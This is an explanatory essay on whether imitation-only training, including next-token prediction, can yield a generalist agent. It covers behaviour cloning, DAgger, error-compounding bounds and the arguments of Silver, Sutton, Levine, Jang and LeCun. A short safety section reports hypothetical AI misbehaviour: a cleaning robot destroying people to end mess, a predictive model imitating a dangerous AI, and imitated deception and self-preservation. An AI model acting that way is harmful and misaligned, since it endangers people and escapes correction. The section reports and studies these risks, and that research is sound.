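# Can Supervised Learning Alone Produce a Generalist Agent? The Limits of Imitation-Only Training

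## Policies, imitation and what counts as imitation-only training

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of others acting. The recordings may show a person driving, a program playing an Atari game or, on an interpretation explained below, millions of people writing. Some researchers hold that a system trained only to predict recorded behaviour cannot become a generalist agent, one that acts well across many tasks, including tasks nobody demonstrated. Others hold that a model must learn the skills of the people who produced the data in order to predict it, if the data is broad enough. Whether these views conflict depends on what each side means by "only", "imitation" and "generalist".

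### The loop of observation and action

A self-driving car uses a camera image to pick a steering angle, then moves, and the next image depends on where it has moved to. The system that chooses is the agent, and everything its choices act on is the environment. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robotics around this closed loop, because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and what it can observe next. A program that sorts photographs has no such loop, because mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

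A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ given the observations $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, $T$. Horizons get long quickly: a car that adjusts its steering 25 times a second makes 2,250 decisions in a minute and a half. A reward is a number $r_t$ that scores a single step, for instance one point for every moment the car stays in its lane. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

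$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The small $\pi$ under the average matters more than it may seem. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of situations and actions in an episode) as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

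At every step, one factor belongs to the policy and one to the environment. Changing the policy also changes the situations the agent meets, so a policy that learned from one set of situations may face a different set once it acts. This difference is called distribution shift.

### Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning

Supervised learning fits a model to pairs of inputs and labels, on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same source as the training inputs. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy from the recorded behaviour of a person or program, called the demonstrator. The input is what the demonstrator observed and the label is what the demonstrator did. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", though not all demonstrators are skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also use the word in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, but stress that their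 expert is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal.

The approach goes back to ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering curvature, after which it drove a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. This version did not imitate a human driver, though that was planned. Two years later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn in under five minutes by watching a person drive, and that it then drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

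The standard way to score a cloned policy is the negative log-probability of the recorded action. For $N$ recorded pairs of observation and action,

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

and training adjusts the policy to make $L$ small. A policy that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.7 pays 0.36 for it; one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. Suppose that drivers reach the same junction ten times, turn left on seven occasions and turn right on three. The policy with the lowest loss turns left with probability 0.7. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) points out that this is the same kind of loss that supervised learning uses in vision and language. Where actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, engineers often minimise squared error instead, and this can go badly wrong. Liu, in *Imitation Learning*, a set of course notes, gives the usual example: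 the average of a left turn and a right turn is straight ahead, which no driver chose.

No reward appears in the formula, so the learner would copy bad driving as readily as good driving. The average is also taken over situations the demonstrator got into, whereas the learner will have to act in situations that its own actions lead to. Pomerleau saw this problem early. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his remedy, which was to shift each camera image sideways in software, by up to seven steps of 25 centimetres in either direction, and to correct the steering label for each shifted copy. The corrected labels came from geometry rather than from a driver, so even the founding example of behaviour cloning was not quite pure imitation.

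The original recordings lacked coverage, the extent to which a dataset includes the situations and actions that a good policy would need. Recordings can also mislead by leaving out the reason for an action. If a driver hears a siren and pulls over, the camera records the manoeuvre but not the siren. The siren is a confounder, a hidden factor that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome.

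Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a policy to raise a reward, usually on the results of the policy's own actions. The car isn't told which way it should have steered. It receives a reward, perhaps many decisions later, and the algorithm has to work out which decisions earned it. The car must also sometimes try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are. This exploration is dangerous on a public road, and Gammelli and colleagues give its cost and risk as a main reason to prefer demonstrations. But RL, unlike behaviour cloning, gets on-policy data, which is data collected in the situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to.

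The two methods also have different objectives. RL aims to maximize $J(\pi)$. In Foster and colleagues' theory of imitation, the goal is to reduce $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$, the demonstrator's value minus the learner's. A learner that exactly matches a mediocre driver meets this goal, because the difference is zero.

### Why next-token prediction is behaviour cloning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly human writing. The model at the end of this stage is called a base model. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie connect this to driving in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*: the tokens so far are the observation, the next token is the action, and the human writer is the demonstrator.

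The correspondence is exact. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it. Take the negative logarithm and the product becomes a sum:

$$-\log p(w_1,\dots,w_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Apart from the division by $N$, which doesn't affect which policy is best, this is the behaviour cloning loss from the previous section applied to text instead of driving. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats text generation as a special case of imitation learning, where the state is the prompt plus everything written since. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a language model to predict chosen example responses, has the same form but uses a smaller, more selective dataset. *Imitating Language via Scalable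 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and SFT as predominantly imitation learning.

The equivalence means that theorems about behaviour cloning apply to language models wherever their other assumptions hold. But the environment is unusually simple when a model only generates text, because each new observation is the old text plus the token the model just emitted. In driving, what happens after a turn of the wheel depends on physics that the learner may not know. Text generation loses its simplicity once the model operates a web browser or a robot, because responses from the outside world then enter the text. The equivalence also doesn't establish whether a model that predicts text well will act well.

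### Three meanings of "generalist"

In the weakest sense, a generalist is competent at many tasks that its training data demonstrate. ALVINN was not a generalist even in this sense, because Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and was still looking for ways to combine them. A single network that handled all four would meet this definition.

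A more demanding sense requires competence at tasks that nobody demonstrated. From here on, "generalist policy" means one policy that acts competently across many tasks and environments, including some absent from its training data. How new a task has to be is a matter of degree. ALVINN could drive along stretches of road it had never seen, which is a new situation within an old task. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to cross a city from a demonstrator's routes. If it has only learned to turn right at a certain junction, it may fail at junctions the demonstrator never visited, but if it has learned what the routes had in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own. They use the example to argue for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then optimises a policy for it. The example alone doesn't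 settle the matter, because a defender of cloning can answer that a large model trained on enough routes might pick up the same regularities without inferring a reward function.

In the last sense, a generalist is a system that can learn new tasks after its developers have finished training it. Gao and colleagues distinguish new observations, which change a robot's next action while its parameters stay fixed, from training, which changes the parameters. In language models, the first includes in-context learning, where a model improves within one run by using information in its input, with its weights unchanged. An imitation-only system can learn from its own experience only in this way or by keeping notes in external memory, because if its weights were updated from its own attempts, it would no longer be imitation-only.

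The answer may differ for each of these. A method might easily give breadth over demonstrated tasks, extend to undemonstrated ones only within limits, and give no lasting ability to learn. How well the agent performs any given task is a separate question, since a policy can be very broad and still no better than its demonstrators.

### Boundary cases

Here, imitation-only training means training solely to predict recorded actions or tokens in a dataset that is fixed in advance and includes no data from the learner's own behaviour. Several common methods meet part of this definition. For each one, it helps to ask separately whether the learner only imitates and where, if anywhere, a person or process optimised for success.

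| Method | Is the learner imitation-only? | Where the optimisation for success took place |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RL: reward-maximising training on a fixed dataset | No, since its training objective includes reward | In the learner's training, using recorded rewards |
| Return conditioning: the model predicts actions given the outcome that followed, and a user then asks for a good outcome | Yes | Not in training; the request at run time selects for success |
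| Training only on filtered successes | Yes if others produced the recordings; no if the learner did | In the filter, and in whoever produced the successes |
| Asking the demonstrator for corrections | No, since the learner's behaviour determines which situations enter the data | In the demonstrator, if anywhere |
| Distillation (training one model to predict the outputs of another) from a teacher trained by RL | Yes if the teacher's outputs form a fixed dataset | In the teacher's training |
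| Adding search at run time | The trained network, yes; the complete agent, no | In the search, while the agent runs |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Return conditioning and filtering both use information about success, and Gammelli and colleagues class them as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". Piché, Pardiñas and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning*, also count such methods as offline RL, as simple as behaviour cloning but with the benefit of recorded returns. The table classifies methods by what training adjusts the weights to do. A return-conditioned model still learns to predict what the demonstrator did, with the return as an extra input, and so does a model whose data was filtered once, before training. The distinction is a fine one, though, because filtering amounts to giving each recording a weight of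 one or zero. A method that instead weights each action by a learned estimate of its advantage has moved reward into the training itself, which makes it offline RL.

Filtering deserves a closer look because there is a proof that it does some of RL's work. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that training on filtered successes maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let the recordings come from a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and assume that the learner never does anything $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would never do. Then

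$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]\,\log \pi(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}$$

because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$. The expression on the right is, up to scale and sign, the cloning loss on the successful recordings alone. Lowering that loss raises a floor under the expected reward. The floor touches the true value only while the learner behaves like $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the successes, and it can drop far below as the two diverge, so the result does not make filtering a full substitute for RL.

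Who produced the recordings matters as much as how they were filtered. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) separates ordinary fine-tuning, which uses a fixed dataset independent of the model, from methods such as STaR and ReST, which can have the model generate attempts, keep the good ones and train on them. Both may use the same loss, but a model that trains on its own good attempts is learning by trial and error.

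The same test rules out corrections. In DAgger, the best-known scheme of this kind, the learner acts, the demonstrator labels every situation it reached with the action they would have taken, and the learner trains on the enlarged dataset. DAgger uses no reward, but its data are on-policy, so a defence of it does not extend to training on static recordings. Agents that use search also fail the test, because they optimise at every move even if the cloned network inside the search is a pure imitator. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classifies the tree search of the Go program AlphaGo as decision-time planning, in which the program looks ahead through possible moves before it commits to one.

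For distillation, the answer "yes" is correct but can mislead. Foster and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game by training a demonstrator with RL and then cloning it. This is a fair test of cloning, but it would be poor evidence that walking needs no RL. Current practice often combines several rows of the table. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Its developers had proprietary models attempt the questions, kept 33,000 trajectories that passed checks, including one for a correct final answer, and fine-tuned their own model on these with the ordinary log-probability loss. The learner only imitates at that stage, but the filter has already selected for success, and the trajectories also reflect however the proprietary models were trained. Anyone who cites such an agent as evidence that imitation is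 enough has to specify whether they mean enough for the learner or for the whole chain that produced its data.

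## The case against static data, and the case for it

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against imitation-only training, almost in passing. Its main subject is the hypothesis that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment will need, and so will acquire, most or all of the abilities that people call intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. All four authors worked at DeepMind. Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, and David Silver helped build AlphaZero, which mastered Go with no reward except the result of each game.

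Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't count against imitation, because two different methods can each be enough. The case against imitation needs separate claims, which Silver and colleagues make in a closing discussion of what else might produce intelligence.

### Squirrels and nut harvesters

They begin with prediction, which they think can help an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. A perfect traffic forecast, for example, doesn't tell a driver where to go. The argument is clearest for models that predict observations, such as the next camera image, and less clear for behaviour cloning, because a model that predicts actions does have a principle for choosing them, which is to do what the demonstrator would have done.

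Silver and colleagues have a different objection to that principle. They allow that enough human data might conceivably produce every human ability, but deny that it could be enough for an agent that must pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. An example they use for another purpose illustrates this. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might have to study tides, quarry stone and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. No demonstrator has ever had that goal, so recordings of people don't contain a good policy for it.

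Finally, they argue that offline learning, from any dataset fixed in advance, may be enough only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. A large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, is unlikely to show everything needed to build a nut harvester. An agent may generalise somewhat from the data, but in a complex environment it will do so imperfectly, and the experience that would correct its errors may have almost no chance of appearing in the recordings. An agent that acts for itself can seek out the information it most needs.

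The squirrel example is a little unfair to the case for static data, because a generalist would be trained on human writing, which includes engineering manuals, botany and descriptions of farm machinery. Suppose a model trained on all this designed a working nut harvester. If the problem counts as "largely solved" because the parts were in the data, it is hard to imagine a success that would refute the claim, and if it doesn't count, the claim is false. The claim is testable only if someone specifies in advance how far a task must be from the recordings to count as unsolved.

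### The era of experience and the big world

Four years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton conceded much more to imitation. They accept that training on human data gave language models a generality that earlier RL systems lacked, and that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level. But they object to relying on it for further progress. They argue that high-quality human data is running out, that it by definition doesn't contain new theorems or technologies, and that any fixed procedure for generating artificial data will fall behind as the agent improves. They propose using data from the agent's own interaction with its environment, because this data becomes harder and more informative as the agent gets better.

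Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks each proof. The example may be unusually favorable to their argument, because a proof checker gives fast, exact feedback and few environments do. Since AlphaProof began with human proofs, it supports imitation followed by RL and doesn't show how far either would have got alone.

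Silver and Sutton also object to some kinds of RL. If a human expert judges an agent's cake recipe before anyone has baked it, the agent can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. They would rather reward the agent according to whether people liked the cake. They have the same worry about reasoning. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only experiments could have got it beyond that. Their argument is that agents need to test their ideas against the world, so it applies to every method that learns only from human opinion.

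Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, give another reason why an agent always needs contact with the world. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they describe the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a severe approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to keep learning as it moves. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, engineers would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

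Sutton makes a more radical claim in the same interview, that no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody supplies examples of how its muscles should twitch. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscle movements will produce the word. This may be right about animals, but it is a weaker argument about machines, because engineers can provide the labels that a child lacks. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025) that the company's researchers had collected data by operating their robots remotely. This method records the right commands for the robot's own motors.

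Silver and Sutton have both founded companies based on these views. Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Neither wants to discard existing human knowledge, and Javed is happy for developers to pretrain as much as they like, provided the model can keep learning afterwards.

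### Levine's objection to imitation

Levine also concludes that imitation is not enough, but doesn't blame the recorded data. *Offline RL and Large Language Models* (2022) describes a language model as a model of which buttons people press on their keyboards. The only reason for it to favour the right answer to a mathematics problem is that people typed wrong ones less often. It is also trained as much to sound like a person as to be correct, which Levine compares to an architect too busy with authentic Greco-Roman columns to check that the building will stand.

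The proposed fix is offline RL, which uses the same recordings to learn a value function that estimates the future reward from each action. Levine imagines a technical support desk with two experts, one friendly and the other technically brilliant. The friendly one calms an angry customer but then gives a wrong answer. An imitator trained only on successes would never see that conversation. Offline RL can learn from it that kindness improves a customer's mood, and from other conversations that customers in a good mood stay patient through a long repair. By combining the two, the resulting agent could solve a case that neither expert solved.

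Levine's group also trained three agents on the same recorded conversations, in which a speaker asks questions to guess which picture someone has in mind. The researchers rewarded one agent for guessing correctly, penalised another for questions that drew a yes or no, and penalised the third for any question that drew an uninformative reply. Only the reward determined which kinds of question each agent should prefer.

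In an earlier essay, *Understanding the World Through Action*, Levine (2021) argues more broadly that an agent able to bring about any outcome it is asked for must know how its actions affect the world, so training it to reach many different goals should teach it cause and effect. Levine pictures a household robot that practises in its spare time or, where real practice is too costly, "plays" in its memories by working out from old recordings how it could have reached other outcomes. The recordings show only what happened after the action the robot took, so it must estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened after a different action. Levine admits that this is very hard in general. Offline RL also lacks a good equivalent of the validation set, the held-out data that engineers use to check whether a supervised model is working.

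The critics disagree about the remedy. Silver and colleagues think static data are the bottleneck, while Levine thinks the imitation objective wastes the data. Levine acknowledges in an invited talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robotic learning systems still rely mainly on supervised demonstrations.

### Jang's recipe: learn every policy, then ask

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, starts from the same engineering problem but reaches the opposite view. In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), he argues that generalising to the desired behaviour may be easier than optimising for it directly.

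Jang argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever model design. If so, the best training method is the one that can train a large model on diverse data fastest. Supervised learning does this very well because it is stable, it handles tens of thousands of examples at a time, and each example comes with its answer.

Jang calls RL "not a great data sponge". Engineers have no perfect policy to supply the right action in every situation as training data, so they have to estimate from the results of whole episodes which changes would help. Measuring a success rate near one half to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 trials, and a general-purpose robot might have millions of tasks. By an estimate that Jang calls hand-wavy, the number of episodes needed grows with the variety of starting situations multiplied by the variety of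 actions that might explain the result, and the learner needs that many again for every update.

Offline RL avoids the new episodes, but many of its methods train a network towards targets computed with a copy of the same network, so errors can compound. Jang's colleagues tried several such methods on large robotics problems and found them harder to get working than plain behaviour cloning.

Jang therefore proposes to stop searching for the best policy and learn all of them. The recipe extends return conditioning from the total reward to any description $g$ of what happened, such as the player's skill or a sentence in English. The model trains on good and bad behaviour alike, and the user then asks for $g^\star$, the description they want:

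$$\text{train } p(a \mid s, g) \text{ on many different } g, \quad \text{then act with } p(a \mid s, g^\star)$$

Jang cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, whose developers found that imitating all players, with skill level as an input, worked better than imitating only the experts. The proposal is ambitious because $g^\star$ need not appear in the data. DALL-E, an image generator, could draw a banana performing stand-up comedy, although Jang thought, without having checked, that its training data contained no such picture. Perhaps a policy could similarly combine skills it has learned.

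Jang would go further and apply the recipe to learning itself. RL takes a policy with parameters $\theta_n$ and some experience $\tau$, and produces a better policy $\theta_{n+1}$. A supervised model could in principle learn that mapping from examples of improvement:

$$f : (\theta_n, \tau) \to \theta_{n+1}$$

The resulting system would improve with experience even though no RL algorithm had trained it. Jang argues that improving from experience is a behaviour, and that a model can learn a behaviour in more than one way.

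Levine's goal-seeking policy has almost exactly the same form as Jang's model, since both take a situation and a goal and return an action. But Jang's model learns from the recordings which actions accompanied a given outcome, while Levine's method tries to estimate which actions would lead to it, even when no single recording covers the whole path. Jang openly relies on the network to close this gap through the "magic of deep learning generalization". The essay offers an engineering principle with promising examples, but no guarantee of how far $g^\star$ can move from the data before generalization fails.

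Another argument for prediction doesn't rely on descriptions. Suppose a model must predict a chess grandmaster's next move in a position that has never occurred before. Three moves look natural, and a model that knows only what natural moves look like gives each a probability of one third. If the grandmaster plays one of them, that model's loss is 1.10. A model that can calculate that this move wins a piece might give it a probability of 0.95, for a loss of only 0.05. Memorizing past games can't produce this improvement, because the position is new. To predict experts well in new situations, a model therefore needs something equivalent to their expertise, which makes predicting them about as hard as acting well.

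This answers part of Levine's complaint, since a loss with no term for success can still reward the skills that produce success. But it rewards them only to the extent that the demonstrators had them. If the grandmaster tends to blunder when short of time, the most accurate prediction includes the blunder. Training also never scores the model on situations unlike any in the recordings, so its behaviour there depends on generalisation, as in Jang's proposal.

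### The negative argument in five premises

The critics' objections and Pomerleau's old worry about cars that drift off course can be divided into five premises, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

1. Errors compound. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, reaches a situation that the recordings don't cover and makes a bigger mistake there. To establish this as a limit on imitation, its defenders must show that the learner's shortfall, $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$, grows faster than in proportion to the horizon $T$. They must show it for the best cloning methods, and for data that include recoveries from mistakes.

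2. Records do not reveal cause and effect. A proof would describe two environments that produce identical recordings but call for different actions, so that no learner could tell which one it was in. It would then have to show that broad, realistic data leave such ambiguities in place. Offline RL would face the same ambiguity, so this premise, if true, counts against Levine's remedy as well.

3. Prediction supplies no goal. As a description of the loss function this is beyond dispute. The open question is whether a user can supply the goal later, through a prompt or a requested return. Defenders of the premise must show that such requests fail to select actions that achieve the goal.

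4. Imitators cannot exceed their demonstrators. Much depends on who the imitator is up against: the average demonstrator, the best one, or an imaginary composite with the best skills of all of them. Levine's support agent would beat both experts while using only techniques that one or the other had used. The critics need a ceiling low enough to matter, and tasks that lie above it.

5. A frozen imitator cannot keep learning. Its weights stay fixed by definition, which Sutton treats as decisive. But in a footnote to their essay, Silver and Sutton count adaptation from feedback in a model's input as a form of RL. The premise therefore needs a reason why in-context learning and written notes can't do the work of changing weights.

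Only premise 4 directly concerns whether imitation can surpass people, and only premise 5 whether it can keep learning. The other three could undermine competence at any level, including on familiar tasks. The word "cannot" also requires strong evidence, because a robot's failure after a hundred demonstrations shows little about what it would do after a million.

### What is at stake for safety

Some AI safety researchers see the limits of imitation as a point in its favour. *Reward is enough* also describes a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that such a robot could end the mess for good by destroying its sources, including the pets, the children and their parents. A robot that imitates human cleaners has no such example to copy. Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals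 on their own, though they hope that people can correct a bad reward as its effects appear. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) explore getting powerful help from a purely predictive model by having it predict what capable humans would produce, but they warn that it might instead predict the output of a dangerous AI system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with due uncertainty. It would neither pursue goals nor imitate people, whose behaviour includes deception and self-preservation. Staying close to human behaviour is therefore only partial protection, and it protects less when a user follows Jang's advice and asks for a result better than any human has achieved.

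## Whether small errors compound

Good drivers rarely leave the middle of the road, so Pomerleau's network had to learn from altered images how to return to it. Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proving that the total loss from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. More recent theorems show that the growth can be much slower or much faster, depending on the data, the environment and the policies the learner can represent.

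### The quadratic bound

Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same situation, and each step of a task is worth at most one point. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability, per step of the demonstrator's own runs, that the cloned policy would choose a different action. Until its first mistake, the learner meets the same situations as the demonstrator would. Its chance of making a first mistake at a given step is therefore no higher than its error rate there, and its chance of making any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$. After that it may be somewhere the recordings don't cover, so the derivation assumes the worst, a loss of up to $T$ points:

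$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

Suppose a robot carries a tray for 100 steps, earns a point for each step the tray stays upright, and has a 0.001 chance of tipping it at each step. If a tip ruins the rest of the episode, the robot loses 100 points by tipping the tray at the first step, 99 at the second, and so on, for an average loss of about 4.9 points. If it can right the tray at once, the average loss is only 0.1 points. Over 1,000 steps, the average losses are about 368 points and 1 point. By then, the loss without recovery is growing more slowly than the square of the number of steps, because the robot can't lose more than 1,000 points. This limit is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error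 rate per step.

Quadratic growth isn't just an artefact of a pessimistic derivation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from sequence prediction in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula describes a sequence in which one error makes every later output wrong until another error happens to cancel it. With the tray's numbers, it gives 4.7 mistakes, almost as many as if errors could not cancel.

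### DAgger

A mistake can ruin an episode because recovery is impossible or because the learner never saw how to recover. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, addresses the second case. After a first round of ordinary cloning, the demonstrator labels the situations that the learner reaches, and the learner trains again on all the labels collected so far. This process repeats many times, and the engineer then keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

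To see why this helps, let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and measure $\varepsilon$ on the learner's own runs. Suppose the learner starts an episode and the demonstrator finishes it. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u\varepsilon$ to the loss on average. After $T$ such moves the learner controls the whole episode, and the added loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is linear in $T$ if $u$ stays fixed. DAgger comes within a constant of this bound after roughly $uT$ rounds, provided that the loss function has a suitable shape and that some policy the learner can represent fits the combined data well.

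If the demonstrator could right the tray in one step, $u = 1$ and the loss is 0.1 points. If the tray holds glasses that smash, there is no recovery for DAgger to teach, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. They first trained a simple linear controller on a person's driving, which gave about 1,000 examples per lap. More laps of ordinary demonstrations didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a Mario trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck when he ended up right against one. DAgger collected labels for those positions, and its Mario learned to get unstuck.

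Errors clearly compounded in both experiments, and more data of the same kind didn't help. But the controllers were very simple, and neither experiment shows how a large network trained on recordings that include recoveries would behave.

### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument about language models in talks from 2023. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

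$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.001 raises the chance for the 1,000-token answer to 37%, but an answer of 10,000 tokens then has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that models which generate one token at a time are doomed to go wrong as their answers get longer.

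The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Suppose instead that a model makes errors in only 5% of its answers, and gets a fifth of the tokens wrong in those. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 95% of its answers contain no errors, however long they are. A model may also be less likely to make errors later in an answer if it finds the right approach early.

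LeCun's formula also assumes that no error can be corrected. But a model that writes a false step in a calculation can correct it a few lines later. If it corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate in the example falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and a 1,000-token answer succeeds about 90% of the time. Whether a model trained only on recorded text learns to correct itself is an empirical question, which the formula can't settle because it assumes the answer is no.

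Ross and colleagues provide limited evidence on sequences of symbols. They trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue. The program read 83.6% of letters correctly after ordinary supervised training, in which the previous letter it was given was always correct, and 85.5% after training with DAgger. The gap may be small because most of the input was the image of the next letter, which an earlier mistake could not change.

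### A guarantee without the horizon

Ross and Bagnell's theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given, so it leaves open how low training can push the error and whether mistakes cluster. Foster and colleagues analyse both together, for cloning with the negative log-probability loss that language models also use. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can choose from, $|\Pi|$ their number, $R$ the maximum total reward in an episode and $m$ the number of recorded episodes. For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

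$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded episodes, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether an episode lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

The bound does not depend on $T$ if three conditions hold. First, the set $\Pi$ must contain the demonstrator's policy. Second, the total reward must stay within $R$ as episodes get longer. If every step can add a point, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly. Third, $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with $T$, which is reasonable when one network chooses every action. If the learner instead has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ adds another factor of $T$, and the bound grows quadratically again when every step can add a point.

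The proof replaces the error rate per step with the chance that an episode contains any disagreement between learner and demonstrator. Both meet the same situations up to the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. Training on the demonstrator's runs therefore directly reduces the chance of a disagreement on the learner's runs, which removes distribution shift from the calculation. The log loss summed over an episode scores all its actions together, and with $m$ recordings the chance of a disagreement falls in proportion to $1/m$. Ross and Bagnell's derivation adds up $T$ separate chances of error, one for each step, which greatly overstates the risk when mistakes cluster in a few bad episodes, and LeCun's formula has the same flaw.

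The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator acts partly at random. In that case, if every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy grows with $T^2$ in the worst case. This matters for text because two writers seldom continue a paragraph in the same way. The bound is also a poor guide to how much data a real network needs. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 22 million, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing without more than 100 million episodes, though Foster and colleagues also treat infinite policy classes with finer measures.

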